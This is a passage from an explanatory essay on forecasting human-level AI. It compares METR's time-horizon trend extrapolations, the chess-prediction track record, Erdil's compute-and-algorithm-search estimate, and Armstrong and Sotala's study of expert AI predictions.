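A trend in performance reflects both difficulty and pace without measuring either. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR's May 2026 update puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

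The table extends the trend from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested that model. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Several later estimates are close to four months, including one by the UK AI Security Institute for the stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

| Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
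|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

These dates are much closer together than those based on estimates of difficulty, but they depend on the trend continuing well beyond the measurements. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test models at that level properly. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size matters little, because at a doubling time of four months it moves the dates by less than six weeks.

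A forecaster still has to decide what horizon a model must reach to count as machine intelligence. A model that completes half of all month-long tasks may be very useful, but it does not meet Davidson's definition if it fails at many things that people can do.

Computer chess shows how well extrapolating a trend can work when the goal is clear. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the human champion. As Muehlhauser recounts, only one of 43 gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen gave earlier dates, 28 gave later ones, and one thought it would never happen. Eleven expected it in 2010 or later, although programs had been improving steadily for two decades. People who extrapolated that improvement got almost exactly the right year.

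### The case for starting from difficulty

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. He argues that they are a poor guide for tasks it can't do at all, because scores don't rise steadily from zero. In a 2016 article, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. He didn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities nine years later.

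Erdil also criticises a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to be productive mainly on tasks that programmers can specify exactly. Language models now do many tasks whose steps nobody has specified. He has a similar objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of current models but expects future systems to do tasks that current ones can't.

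His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and developers already have that much computing for training. They still need an equally good learning algorithm. He infers from the genome that such an algorithm takes up much less than 100 million bytes, and from thermodynamic limits on evolution that a search could find it with far fewer than 10^45 operations.

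Like Cotton-Barratt, Erdil then spreads his belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from the computing already used up to 10^45 operations. He puts the amount used so far at between 10^26 and 10^30, and expects it to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, that growth covers three of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 per cent chance. Starting from 10^26, it covers three of nineteen, or 16 per cent. He halves the 20 per cent because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

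He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing than a brain does. But the calculation also treats all the computing used for AI as a search for algorithms, although a long training run may test only one design. If only a thousandth of the computing goes into the search, the starting point is 10^27 and the probability falls from 20 per cent to 17. As in Cotton-Barratt's example, large errors in the inputs change the probability only slightly, so new evidence about them can't easily improve the forecast much.

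### Doubts about experts' dates

Many published dates for AI are not based on a model. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human abilities, from a database that goes back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, which sometimes required judging what the forecaster meant.

Experts often disagreed by fifty years or more about when AI would arrive. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similarly distributed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell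 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The sample may be biased because, as Muehlhauser notes, people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Still, we have good reason to expect experts to do badly at this task. People learn to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years gets no quick feedback, and the event happens only once.

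Armstrong and Sotala have more confidence in experts who break the problem into parts or present their reasoning as a model, because others can then examine the assumptions. Simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied the criteria for them. But forecasters still have to choose the first-trial probability in Davidson's model, or the highest plausible difficulty in Cotton-Barratt's, and they don't get quick feedback on those choices either.
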